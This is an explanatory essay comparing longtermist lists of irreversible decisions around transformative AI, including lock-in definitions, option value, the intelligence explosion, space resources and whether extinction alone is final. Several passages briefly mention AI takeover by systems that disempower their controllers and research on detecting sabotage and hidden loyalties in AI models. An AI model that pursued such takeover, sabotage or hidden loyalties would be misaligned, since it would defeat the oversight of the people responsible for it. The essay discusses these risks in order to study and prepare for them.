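# Which Decisions Around Transformative AI Would Be Irreversible? The Competing Lists

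## What makes a decision irreversible, and why list such decisions now?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers who expect it within decades have warned that it will force choices that later generations could not reverse. Several have listed such choices, including what the most capable systems will value, who will own the resources of space, and what rights minds that run on computers will have. Most of these writers are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Their lists differ, partly because "irreversible" can mean different things.

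### Cannot, costly, or never will

Human extinction is irreversible because nobody would be left to reverse it. People can repeal a constitution, though this takes votes, money or sometimes bloodshed. A decision can also be permanent because those who could easily reverse it don't want to. A ruler who commands an army of obedient machines could dissolve the regime at any time, but never does because the regime suits the ruler. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a less dramatic case, a "desired dystopia" whose inhabitants want the world they have, although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. *What is Lock-In?*, from Formation Research, a group that studies these questions, presents Ord's account alongside others.

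If we define irreversible decisions only as those people are unable to change, we leave out an obedient army and a dystopia whose inhabitants are content, which are among the cases that most worry writers on the subject.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The usual word for such lasting outcomes is "lock-in". Ord applied it to a civilisation when key aspects of its future become "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) departs from this wording. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do.) Ord's definition depends on whether somebody is able to make a change, and with machines it soon becomes unclear who that somebody is. For example, if engineers build an AI system to enforce a constitution and to dislike every amendment, it is hard to say whether the system is able to amend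 it.

Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in in terms of predictability. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones that would be assigned by an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and who treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition, and so is the moment when independent groups have sent settlers into space in different directions and can never again coordinate.

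An acknowledged drawback of the definition is that it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's first guess in the same class as a thoughtful society that stays open to changing its mind but, after long reflection, probably won't.

William MacAskill, a philosopher, prefers another concept. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he looks for effects that meet three conditions:

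- They could easily have failed to occur, had history gone a different way.
- They will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
- They change how good one should expect future civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

The condition about value excludes many lasting effects. Who meets whom at a party may change the future forever by affecting which children are born, but that effect doesn't meet the condition if nobody can tell whether it does good or harm.

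MacAskill finds "lock-in" awkward because the word suggests a state with no exit. In the scenarios he most wants to describe, powerful people keep shaping society in a certain way even though they could change course. Redefining the word as persistence doesn't help much either. A loose standard includes trivial cases. Formation Research, for example, counts any feature that stays stable for a long time, so it accepts the Great Wall of China as a lock-in, though not one it cares about. But if the standard is too strict, it excludes a society that alternates forever between boom and bust.

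Some turning points also matter even if they don't make anything in particular permanent. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task). The dominant country's system of government might later change completely, but which country became dominant could still affect how good the long-run future is likely to be.

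He calls the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows, and thinks it describes a large amount of predictable path-dependence. The two works therefore disagree more about terminology than about substance. The choice of term still affects the lists, because asking whether something is locked in invites a yes or no answer. Path-dependence comes in degrees, so a decision can be listed for making an outcome more or less likely.

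A decision that is only hard to undo when it is made can also become one that nobody ever undoes. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government who can secure their position for only ten years may use that time to secure twenty more, and then use the twenty to secure forty. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a group need not achieve full stability at the start, have all the technology for it, or even know exactly what it wants to preserve. Past attempts at lasting rule have often failed (the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years), so the argument depends on the claim that AI would remove the usual causes of failure.

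### What waiting is worth

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out one form of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Mäler presents their reasoning as a decision tree in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002). A decision-maker can develop a piece of wild land now, or preserve it for one period and then choose again. Development has a known value and is final. Preservation will turn out to be worth either more or less than development, but nobody yet knows which.

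If the answer will arrive before the second choice, preserving the land now becomes more attractive, because the decision-maker can keep it in the good case and develop it in the bad one. In this all-or-nothing setting, the prospect of information can change the best first choice from developing to preserving, but cannot change it from preserving to developing.

Arrow and Fisher called this extra worth "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. Even a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome has the same reason to wait.

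Suppose a legislature is considering a rule for AI that it could never repeal. The rule will prove to be worth +100 or −60, with equal chance. Adopting it today is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (−60) = 20

on average, so a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits favours adoption. Now suppose that waiting costs 5 and reveals which case holds. The legislature will then adopt the rule if it is good and drop it if it is bad, which is worth

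½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 45.

Waiting wins by 25. The information is worth 30, half of the loss of 60 that it averts, and the delay costs 5.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the legislature can repeal the rule. Suppose repeal costs *c* and happens as soon as the rule proves bad, before the harm builds up. Adopting now is then worth 50 − *c*/2, and the gain from waiting is *c*/2 − 5.

| Cost of repeal | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
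|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal impossible | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| 40 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 45 | −5 |

If repeal costs more than 60, nobody will pay for it, so the rule is effectively permanent. If it costs less than 10, waiting is a mistake. If repeal is free, the legislature can make its first choice without considering what it might learn later. Mäler makes this point about any decision that people can reverse completely and for free.

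The legislature often won't know whether it will be able to repeal the rule later. Suppose the rule proves permanent with probability *p* and can otherwise be repealed without loss. The gain from waiting is then 30*p* − 5, which is positive once *p* exceeds one in six. In this example, a modest chance of permanence justifies delay because the possible loss is large and waiting loses little. Mäler proves more generally that someone unsure whether a change is reversible should make a smaller change than if it were certainly reversible, and a smaller one still as the probability of permanence rises.

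When a decision is partly reversible, the decision-maker chooses *how much* to develop, and each unit of restoration costs the same, Mäler finds that expecting to learn more later can make a small first step larger and a large one smaller. He suggests this may explain why serious scholars of climate policy had reached opposite conclusions about whether to cut emissions harder while the science was uncertain.

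The example also assumes that the legislature can choose when to act. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises later work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compare making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. One condition for the comparison is that the decision-maker controls the timing. A rival who can act first takes away that control, and a legislature that waits may find that someone else has made the decision.

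Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", which applies the case for waiting to a whole civilisation. Humanity would first become reasonably safe from existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of its potential), then work out what it values before taking irreversible steps. Critics cited in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry reply that becoming safe would itself require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, the same matters humanity would be reflecting on.

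### A century in a decade

How long anyone can safely wait depends on how fast events move. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century's worth of technological change will probably arrive in less than a decade. The intelligence explosion of the title is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.

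They argue from growth rates. The world's supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. As of early 2025, a model of given ability was becoming roughly ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the effective number of AI researchers by 25 each year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but soon after AI contributes as much as all human researchers, it contributes far more than they do.

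Discoveries grow more slowly than research effort, because people find the easy ideas first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's results. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000, then raise it to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches the human total, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

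The margin looks enormous, but the allowance for physical bottlenecks is assumed, not measured. Having more minds available doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply much of the century's progress by themselves. In a footnote, though, they consider a model in which research becomes steadily harder to divide among many workers, and grant that in this model the case "no longer seems clear". Their forecast is also for a decade that begins soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, and they assume that nobody negotiates a collective slowdown.

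They compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925 to show what such speed would do to decisions. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

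Human thought, elections and committee schedules would keep roughly their old speed while technology sped up, so history would not simply take the same course at a faster pace. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century's technology arriving on its actual dates, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI has advanced well beyond the systems they extrapolated from in March 2025. Leading models in late 2026 work for long stretches on problems in software, mathematics and research, though matching people at nearly all cognitive work is still beyond them. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman links faster progress in general AI capabilities to models that use more computing power on each task. He adds that within the past year laboratories have begun to master models that keep improving, perhaps only in some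 fields, when given more computing power per task than they used in training.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for identifying hard-to-reverse choices in advance mainly because institutions that learn by trial and error over a human lifetime would have little time to learn in such a decade. They call the developments that would raise these choices "grand challenges". They measure value on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about handling it would change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least a thousandth of that range. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources for ever would qualify, although humanity would keep most of its potential. So would the risk of a stable global tyranny that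 a revolution could overthrow but very probably never would.

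## What do the main lists contain?

MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on 11 March 2025 to argue against an all-or-nothing view of advanced AI. On that view everything depends on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people intend. If people fail at it, they lose control for good. If they succeed, they can hand every remaining problem to the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with ten grand challenges, most of which would remain even if alignment succeeded:

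- AI takeover: systems with goals of their own disempower the people trying to control them.
- Highly destructive technologies: these include engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear arsenals and drone swarms. One lethal, insect-sized drone for every living person would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- Power-concentrating mechanisms: an army of obedient machines would free a ruler from depending on supporters, and a leading company might build such an army itself.
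- Value lock-in mechanisms: this entry covers surveillance, AI systems with permanent values, unbreakable commitments, techniques for reshaping human preferences, and world government.
- AI agents and digital minds: societies must decide who is liable for what AI agents do, and whether minds that run on computers deserve protection or rights.
- Space governance: somebody will set the rules for using the solar system and for settling other stars.
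- New competitive pressures: the least careful countries and companies may grow fastest and pull the others after them.
- Epistemic disruption: AI could improve or corrupt the way people form beliefs.
- Abundance: enormous new wealth may or may not reach most people.
- Unknown unknowns: many of the developments that matter are ones nobody has thought of yet.

Whether something counts as a grand challenge depends only on how much is at stake, so it doesn't have to be permanent. The list therefore includes both abundance, an opportunity people might waste, and weapons that could kill most of humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that readers who care only about the next few decades can apply the same idea to those decades.

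Formation Research collects only bad outcomes. Its 2026 catalogue describes three threat models: people lose control to a power-seeking AI, an authoritarian regime uses AI to make itself permanent, or power concentrates over the long term without a deliberate overthrow. An authoritarian regime might emerge from a coup, from a war between great powers that leaves a single world state, or from the decay of democracies whose citizens can no longer reason well together. Power might concentrate gradually through the wealth and political influence of AI companies, or through people's growing reliance on AI systems. The group wants to find neglected ways to intervene, and prioritizes lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent and widespread.

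The catalogue's author describes the sorting as somewhat arbitrary. One reader objected that it had no category for an AI that faithfully serves bad values, for example by giving people good lives while other sentient beings suffer forever. The author agreed that this category was important and not explicitly included.

### Reasons why the future might stop changing

Some longtermists doubt that anyone can steer the far future, except by preventing extinction, because they expect the effects of other choices to fade over long periods. MacAskill responds to them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 3 August 2025), where he gives seven reasons why history might settle into a stable state.

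Four of them would give people more control over the future. Institutions run by AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Rulers who don't die could stay in power. Designers could choose the preferences of new beings, both AI systems and children. People could also fix their own beliefs and preferences so firmly that nothing would change them later.

The remaining three would remove sources of disruption. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would stop upsetting the political order. A single dominant power would face no rivals. Under defence-dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, conquest would stop changing borders.

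MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes spread, to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He presents the figure as his own view, without a calculation.

### Lists of things to do

On the same day, MacAskill published a companion essay that lists actions to take, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Its proposals for delaying decisions that could commit civilisation to one path include preventing autocracy, postponing large claims to space resources, giving new global institutions an expiry date, and slowing the intelligence explosion. His precedent for expiry dates is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating definitive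 ones five years later.

Other actions would improve the path in case delay fails. They concern the governance of whoever builds superintelligence, the values of AI systems, AI rights, the division of space resources, methods of collective decision-making, and catastrophes that would kill billions of people but not everyone. MacAskill warns that he hasn't vetted these ideas deeply and that some may do harm.

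He ends with eight developments for researchers to study: concentration of power, persuasion technology, commitment technology, technology for modifying preferences and beliefs, very accurate lie detection, space settlement, the assignment of rights to AI systems, and global governance. The list doesn't include immortality or the design of new beings, which are both among his seven mechanisms.

Lukas Finnveden, the first author of *AGI and Lock-in*, had compiled a list of projects earlier. Finnveden (2023) addressed *Memo on some neglected topics* to the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, who wanted to know which subjects other than alignment might matter more as AI improved, to help them judge how much of their community-building effort should go to AI safety. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* followed on 3 January 2024. In it, Finnveden proposes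 work that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrived within ten years or so. He devotes one article each to governance, collective reasoning and digital minds, and a fourth to both backup plans for misaligned AI and ways to make AI systems better at cooperating.

The governance article, one of Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), covers AI-assisted coups, threats between states, cheap weapons of mass destruction, and voting in a democracy where creating a new person is as easy as copying software. Finnveden also drafts norms for others to examine. One would bar any country or company from starting an intelligence explosion unless another had already begun or most nations agreed. Another would cap economic and technological growth at five times its 2023 pace. He also sketches a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, drawn from nations in proportion to population, with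 a first round lasting a year.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) lists eight projects, roughly in order of the group's enthusiasm. The first is independent testing of AI models' character, and the second is using AI for big-picture strategic research. The next four are checks for sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI models, deals that reward misaligned models for admitting it, tools for collective reasoning, and tools for coordination. The seventh is a think tank on space governance, and the last is a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would refuse to work for developers that cross agreed red lines.

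### The entries side by side

In the table, "central" means a subject is one of the list's entries or the main subject of one. "Mentioned" means it appears only within a broader entry or in the surrounding discussion. The column for Finnveden's project ideas combines the headings of the whole series with the contents of its governance article.

| Entry | Grand challenges (March 2025) | Seven mechanisms (August 2025) | Actions and research topics (August 2025) | Project ideas (2024) | Threat models (2026) | Concrete projects (2026) |
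|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | central | mentioned | mentioned | central | central | central |
| Values of AI systems | mentioned | central | central | central | mentioned | central |
| Concentrated human power | central | central | central | central | central | central |
| Highly destructive weapons | central | mentioned | central | central | mentioned | mentioned |
| Space resources | central | central | central | absent | absent | central |
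| Rights of digital minds | central | absent | central | central | absent | mentioned |
| Global governance or world government | mentioned | mentioned | central | central | central | mentioned |
| Binding commitments and treaties | mentioned | mentioned | central | central | mentioned | central |
| Altering human minds | mentioned | central | central | mentioned | absent | absent |
| Immortality | absent | central | absent | absent | mentioned | absent |
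| Competitive pressure and gradual handover to AI | central | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | central | absent |
| Persuasion and collective reasoning | central | mentioned | central | central | central | central |
| Sharing of new wealth | central | absent | mentioned | mentioned | central | mentioned |

Concentrated human power is the only subject central to all six lists. This agreement would be stronger evidence of which subjects belong on a list if six separate groups had written them, but Forethought publishes five of the lists and their authors draw on one another. Finnveden writes in the *Project Ideas* series that few of the ideas are original to him. He thanks Moorhouse for comments and credits conversations with MacAskill for some of the proposed norms. MacAskill in turn relies on Finnveden's work on lock-in.

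### Outcomes, technologies, decisions and processes

The rows of the table describe different kinds of things. Dictatorship is an outcome, immortality is a technology, how to allocate star systems is a decision, and competitive pressure is a process whose result nobody chooses.

Authors who agree about a danger can therefore list it under different names. For lasting tyranny, Formation Research lists the regime itself. MacAskill lists the ruler's immortality when he explains why such a regime would last, and he lists rules that would make AI systems refuse to help with a coup when he discusses what people should do. Someone who compared only the headings would miss that all three entries concern the same danger.

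The treatment of space also changes within a single essay. The introduction to *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists widespread settlement of space as an event that could shape the future permanently. The section on mechanisms lists defence-dominance instead and discusses star systems under that heading. *How to Make the Future Better* then presents space as a choice about whether to delay claims to it. Immortality is probably missing from the later essay for a similar reason. It helps explain why power would last, but MacAskill's remedies target the power rather than the long life.

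Some of the disagreement is about more than labels. Assadi's central worry in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. He says agriculture spread this way, through competitive pressure and without anyone choosing it. He identifies three conditions that could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders.

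A world government and defence-dominance are also among the things MacAskill expects to make a political order last. People will see them as remedies if they mainly fear drift and as dangers if they mainly fear a permanent mistake. Two people could therefore disagree about which list a world government belongs on even if they agreed on every fact about how it would work.

To turn an outcome or a technology into an entry on a list of irreversible *decisions*, one has to identify a choice it involves and who would make that choice. Immortality, for instance, might require legislators to decide whether an official who doesn't age may hold office indefinitely. Competitive pressure may involve no comparable choice until somebody creates an institution strong enough to restrain the competitors.

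### What gets an entry onto a list

Authors also use different criteria for including entries, and they state only some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose entries by how much is at stake, while MacAskill requires each of his seven mechanisms to produce persistent path-dependence. Formation Research requires lasting harm, which excludes both beneficial lock-ins and missed opportunities.

Finnveden gives the most weight to how soon an issue will arise, and chose projects with a ten-year horizon in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse use timing to prioritize challenges already on their list. When they discuss what to prepare for now, they rank nanotechnology and the reshaping of human preferences lower because both will probably arrive late.

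Neglect is a separate criterion for inclusion. Finnveden leaves out projects that are mainly about alignment, and in 2026 Forethought looked for work that readers might not have thought much about. MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI takeover but keep the entry short because other writers have covered it well. An author may therefore leave out a subject they consider important, or cover it only briefly, because they think it is already well known.

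The remaining test, often unstated, is whether anyone can do something useful today. It determines what goes on the lists of actions and projects. Finnveden comes close to stating it in the governance article, in an exercise for AI laboratories. He asks how worried people would be if a laboratory never made an intentional decision about some question, and suggests they write down the most worrying questions first, each with a possible solution. The exercise picks out questions where failing to decide is dangerous and a deliberate choice might help, but it can also include matters that a laboratory could easily change later.

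### Space resources under each test

Space resources pass the test of stakes most easily. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, civilisation could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Suppose an agreement has a one-in-ten chance of determining how people divide these resources, and a better division would raise the value of the future by 1% of the range from extinction to the best civilisation. The expected gain is

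0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

which just meets their threshold of a thousandth. The 1% is an assumption. Those who think a good future must be a vast one will put it much higher, while those who care mainly about life on Earth may put it lower.

Permanence is harder to establish, because all three of MacAskill's conditions have to hold. The allocation could clearly go more than one way. Settlers might keep whatever they reach first, governments might auction star systems, or a treaty might divide them by some principle. Whether the first allocation would last depends on whether defending a star system would take few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably would, but know of no standard analysis of the question.

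The predictable effect on value is the least secure of the three. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal share, what future generations and digital people are owed, and how many stars to leave as nature reserves. He says he has no good answers, though he thinks letting the first to arrive keep everything is very unlikely to be the best rule. Despite this uncertainty, he considers lasting lock-in quite a bit more likely for space than for the rights of digital minds.

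How near the decision is depends on which part of space it concerns. Governments may not take settlement of other stars seriously until deep into an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill thinks they might then have only a few years before settlement begins. Forethought cites this lateness as its reason for being much less confident about space governance than about the other projects on its 2026 list.

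Some decisions about space closer to Earth are coming soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In a Forethought podcast of 10 November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. A decision about launches could therefore come years before any decision about stars, and could influence who gets to make the later one.

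Space is also a neglected issue. MacAskill finds that the governments and companies concerned don't seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion, presumably because they consider such expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Forethought estimates that the space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small organisation might have some influence.

It is unclear whether that influence would achieve much. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and he thinks an advocate might succeed without much resistance. Forethought's 2026 list includes a moratorium on interstellar travel, perhaps until 2100. But MacAskill also thinks the world will probably not choose to delay acquiring space resources on a large scale, and he describes American policy on private extraction as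 very permissive.

Formation Research's focus on harm and oppression could leave out the allocation of resources in space altogether. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one country or company could come to dominate all others by claiming resources beyond Earth, without fighting anyone and arguably without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Such an allocation could persist and affect everybody without obviously harming anyone.

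## Is extinction the only outcome that cannot be undone?

Most entries on these lists concern a civilisation that survives. Many longtermists have ranked such entries far below human extinction, because they thought only extinction was sure to have lasting effects. On that view, decisions about star systems or digital minds matter for the long run mainly if they change the chance of extinction.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

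Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, never limited it to extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he distinguished four classes of existential catastrophe. He defined them in relation to "technological maturity", the stage at which humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
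- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse again and again, or simply stop advancing.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of what it could have, and nobody can repair the failure.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them.

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides existential catastrophes more simply, into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He sorts dystopias by who wants them. Competition may push everyone into a world that nobody likes, a small group may force its preferred world on the rest, or nearly everyone may be content with the world they have. For Ord, a collapse that kills most people isn't an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild over several thousand years, because humanity keeps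 its potential.

Bostrom and Ord both require the loss of most of humanity's potential, so a permanent loss of a tenth falls outside their categories. The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a broader concept, trajectory change, in his doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). On a graph of how well the world is going at each moment, extended far into the future, faster economic growth may only shift the same curve earlier, while a trajectory change alters the curve's shape. Even a small alteration can add up to an enormous amount of value if it lasts. Extinction is the extreme case, though writers now mostly use the term for changes in how good the future is if civilisation survives.

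### The chance of an "OK outcome"

Bostrom also proposed "maxipok", the rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

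MacAskill and Assadi attacked the rule in January 2026, in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* and in the longer paper behind it, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their main example, new bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected values are

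without the government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the government: 1.00 × 95 = 95.

Anyone who follows maxipok forms the government, which lowers expected value by 4. Forming it would increase expected value only if the risk of extinction started above 5%.

MacAskill and Assadi separate two effects that any action can have. Its "existential impact" is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a surviving future before the action. Its "trajectory impact" is the change in the value of a surviving future, multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe after the action. In their example, the world government scores +1 on existential impact and −5 on trajectory impact.

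Maxipok would still be safe to follow if trajectory impact were always negligible, and Bostrom gave a reason why it might be. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If they did, the 5% loss would shrink to almost nothing.

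MacAskill and Assadi doubt that good-enough societies converge in this way. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments. Very rich people might satisfy all their private wants and spend the rest of their wealth on moral aims, but those aims could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

Maxipok would also gain support if value had a low upper limit. A peaceful, happy society of a hundred billion people seems to have achieved a good part of what matters. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in torment is plausibly ten times as bad. If goodness levels off and badness doesn't, then with about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst future outweighs the best one so heavily that even a tiny chance of it makes survival worse than extinction in expectation.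 This view would give a reason to welcome extinction, which contradicts Bostrom's recommendation.

Alternatively, the best use of resources might produce a thousand times more value than ordinary uses, so any civilisation that missed it would be close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that even if it is true, different groups may control different star systems, so the total value could be anywhere between nothing and the maximum. Critics have replied that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out, leaving most surviving civilisations about equally good.

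The essay works less well as a refutation of Bostrom, who offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can survive counterexamples if people who follow it usually choose better than they would under another rule. MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. They advise people to avoid bad lock-ins and improve the ones that do occur. This requires judging which lock-ins are bad, whereas maxipok only requires recognising a catastrophe.

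### Washing out

Another argument for putting extinction first is that the effects of everything else either fade or can't be predicted, so they can't guide decisions today. Conquerors, prophets and lawgivers have tried to fix the future, but later wars, inventions and generations have overturned most of their work. Where an effect did last, people at the time could seldom have known whether it would do good. A change in medieval inheritance law may have altered every century since, but its sponsors couldn't have foreseen whether it would make the present better or worse, let alone the next million years.

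Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that the coming decades might be a particularly bad time to attempt anything permanent, because transformative AI would bring new technology unusually fast. New technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power and wiped out the effects of earlier choices.

Christian Tarsney gave the objection a mathematical form in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In his model, someone today makes a desirable state of the world, such as the existence of an advanced civilisation, slightly more likely. Each year after that, with probability *r*, an event puts the world into or out of that state regardless of what anyone did before, and the original effort no longer makes a difference. The chance that the effort still matters after *t* years is about e^(−*rt*), and on average it matters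 for 1/*r* years.

If *r*, the yearly chance that the effort stops mattering, is one in a thousand, the effort has a 37% chance of still mattering after 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Its expected effect also depends on how civilisation develops in the meantime. If civilisation produces the same value every year, the expected effect is proportional to 1/*r*. If it spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the expected effect is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so making *r* ten times smaller multiplies the expected effect by 10,000.

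Nobody knows *r*, and this ignorance helps the longtermist. Suppose *r* is one in a thousand with 99% probability and one in a million with 1% probability. The effort then matters for

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

on average, and more than nine-tenths of that total comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney's verdict is accordingly mixed. The case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but under some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and many people are unwilling to act on those.

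The same model applies to efforts to prevent extinction. Extinction is permanent, but preventing it this decade does little for the distant future if something else kills everyone a few decades later. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate in which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defended the view that extinction is "sticky" in a way that social values are not. He granted that the case for longtermism arguably depends on a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will stay very low once humanity gets through.

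Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, considered what might permanently lower the risk of extinction. The usual answer is settling space, which would put people too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. But distance would also protect ideas and social structures, so whatever makes survival last might make other things last too. The two cases still differ somewhat, because a settlement can change its beliefs many times without dying out.

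An outcome can also be permanent even if a person's actions only make it happen sooner. Vasco Grilo, in another reply to Hutchinson, gives the example of the European Union's ban on battery cages for chickens. He estimates that even if the ban lasts forever, a campaigner who helped to pass it would only have brought the change forward by three to ten years. An action has very long-term effects only if the outcome would otherwise never have happened, or not for a very long time.

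MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux but thinks it could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then comes to rest in one slot. In Tarsney's terms, MacAskill expects new technology to bring *r* close to zero for some features of the world. He told Mogensen that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen guessed that extinction is at least as likely, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

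MacAskill's belief that the flux will end also underlies his forecast that variance will fall by a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. To illustrate the size of that fall, suppose the long-run future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. An event that moved the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, would reduce the variance by a third. Most of the uncertainty could therefore remain at the end of the century.

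In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a greater than 50% chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. This estimate includes effects that nobody could foresee or steer. He conceded that the chance is lower for effects whose direction people could predict, "but not by enough" to change his mind.

### Who would take our place?

Extinction may itself be less final for civilisation than it is for humanity. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers a disaster that kills all humans and spares most other mammals. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology in that time. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. Taking both chances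 as 50%, the region stays empty with probability

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Human extinction would then remove civilisation from the region only a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases it changes who lives there.

How this affects the importance of preventing extinction depends on how good the replacements would be. Let a human civilisation be worth 1 and a replacement worth *v*. Preventing extinction then gains 1 − 0.75*v*. If the replacements are just as good as we are, the gain is 0.25, which is 75% less than if nobody replaced us. If they are half as good, the gain is 0.625. If they are a third better, preventing extinction gains nothing in the long run. So even a person who cares only about extinction has to consider how good a replacement civilisation would be compared with ours.

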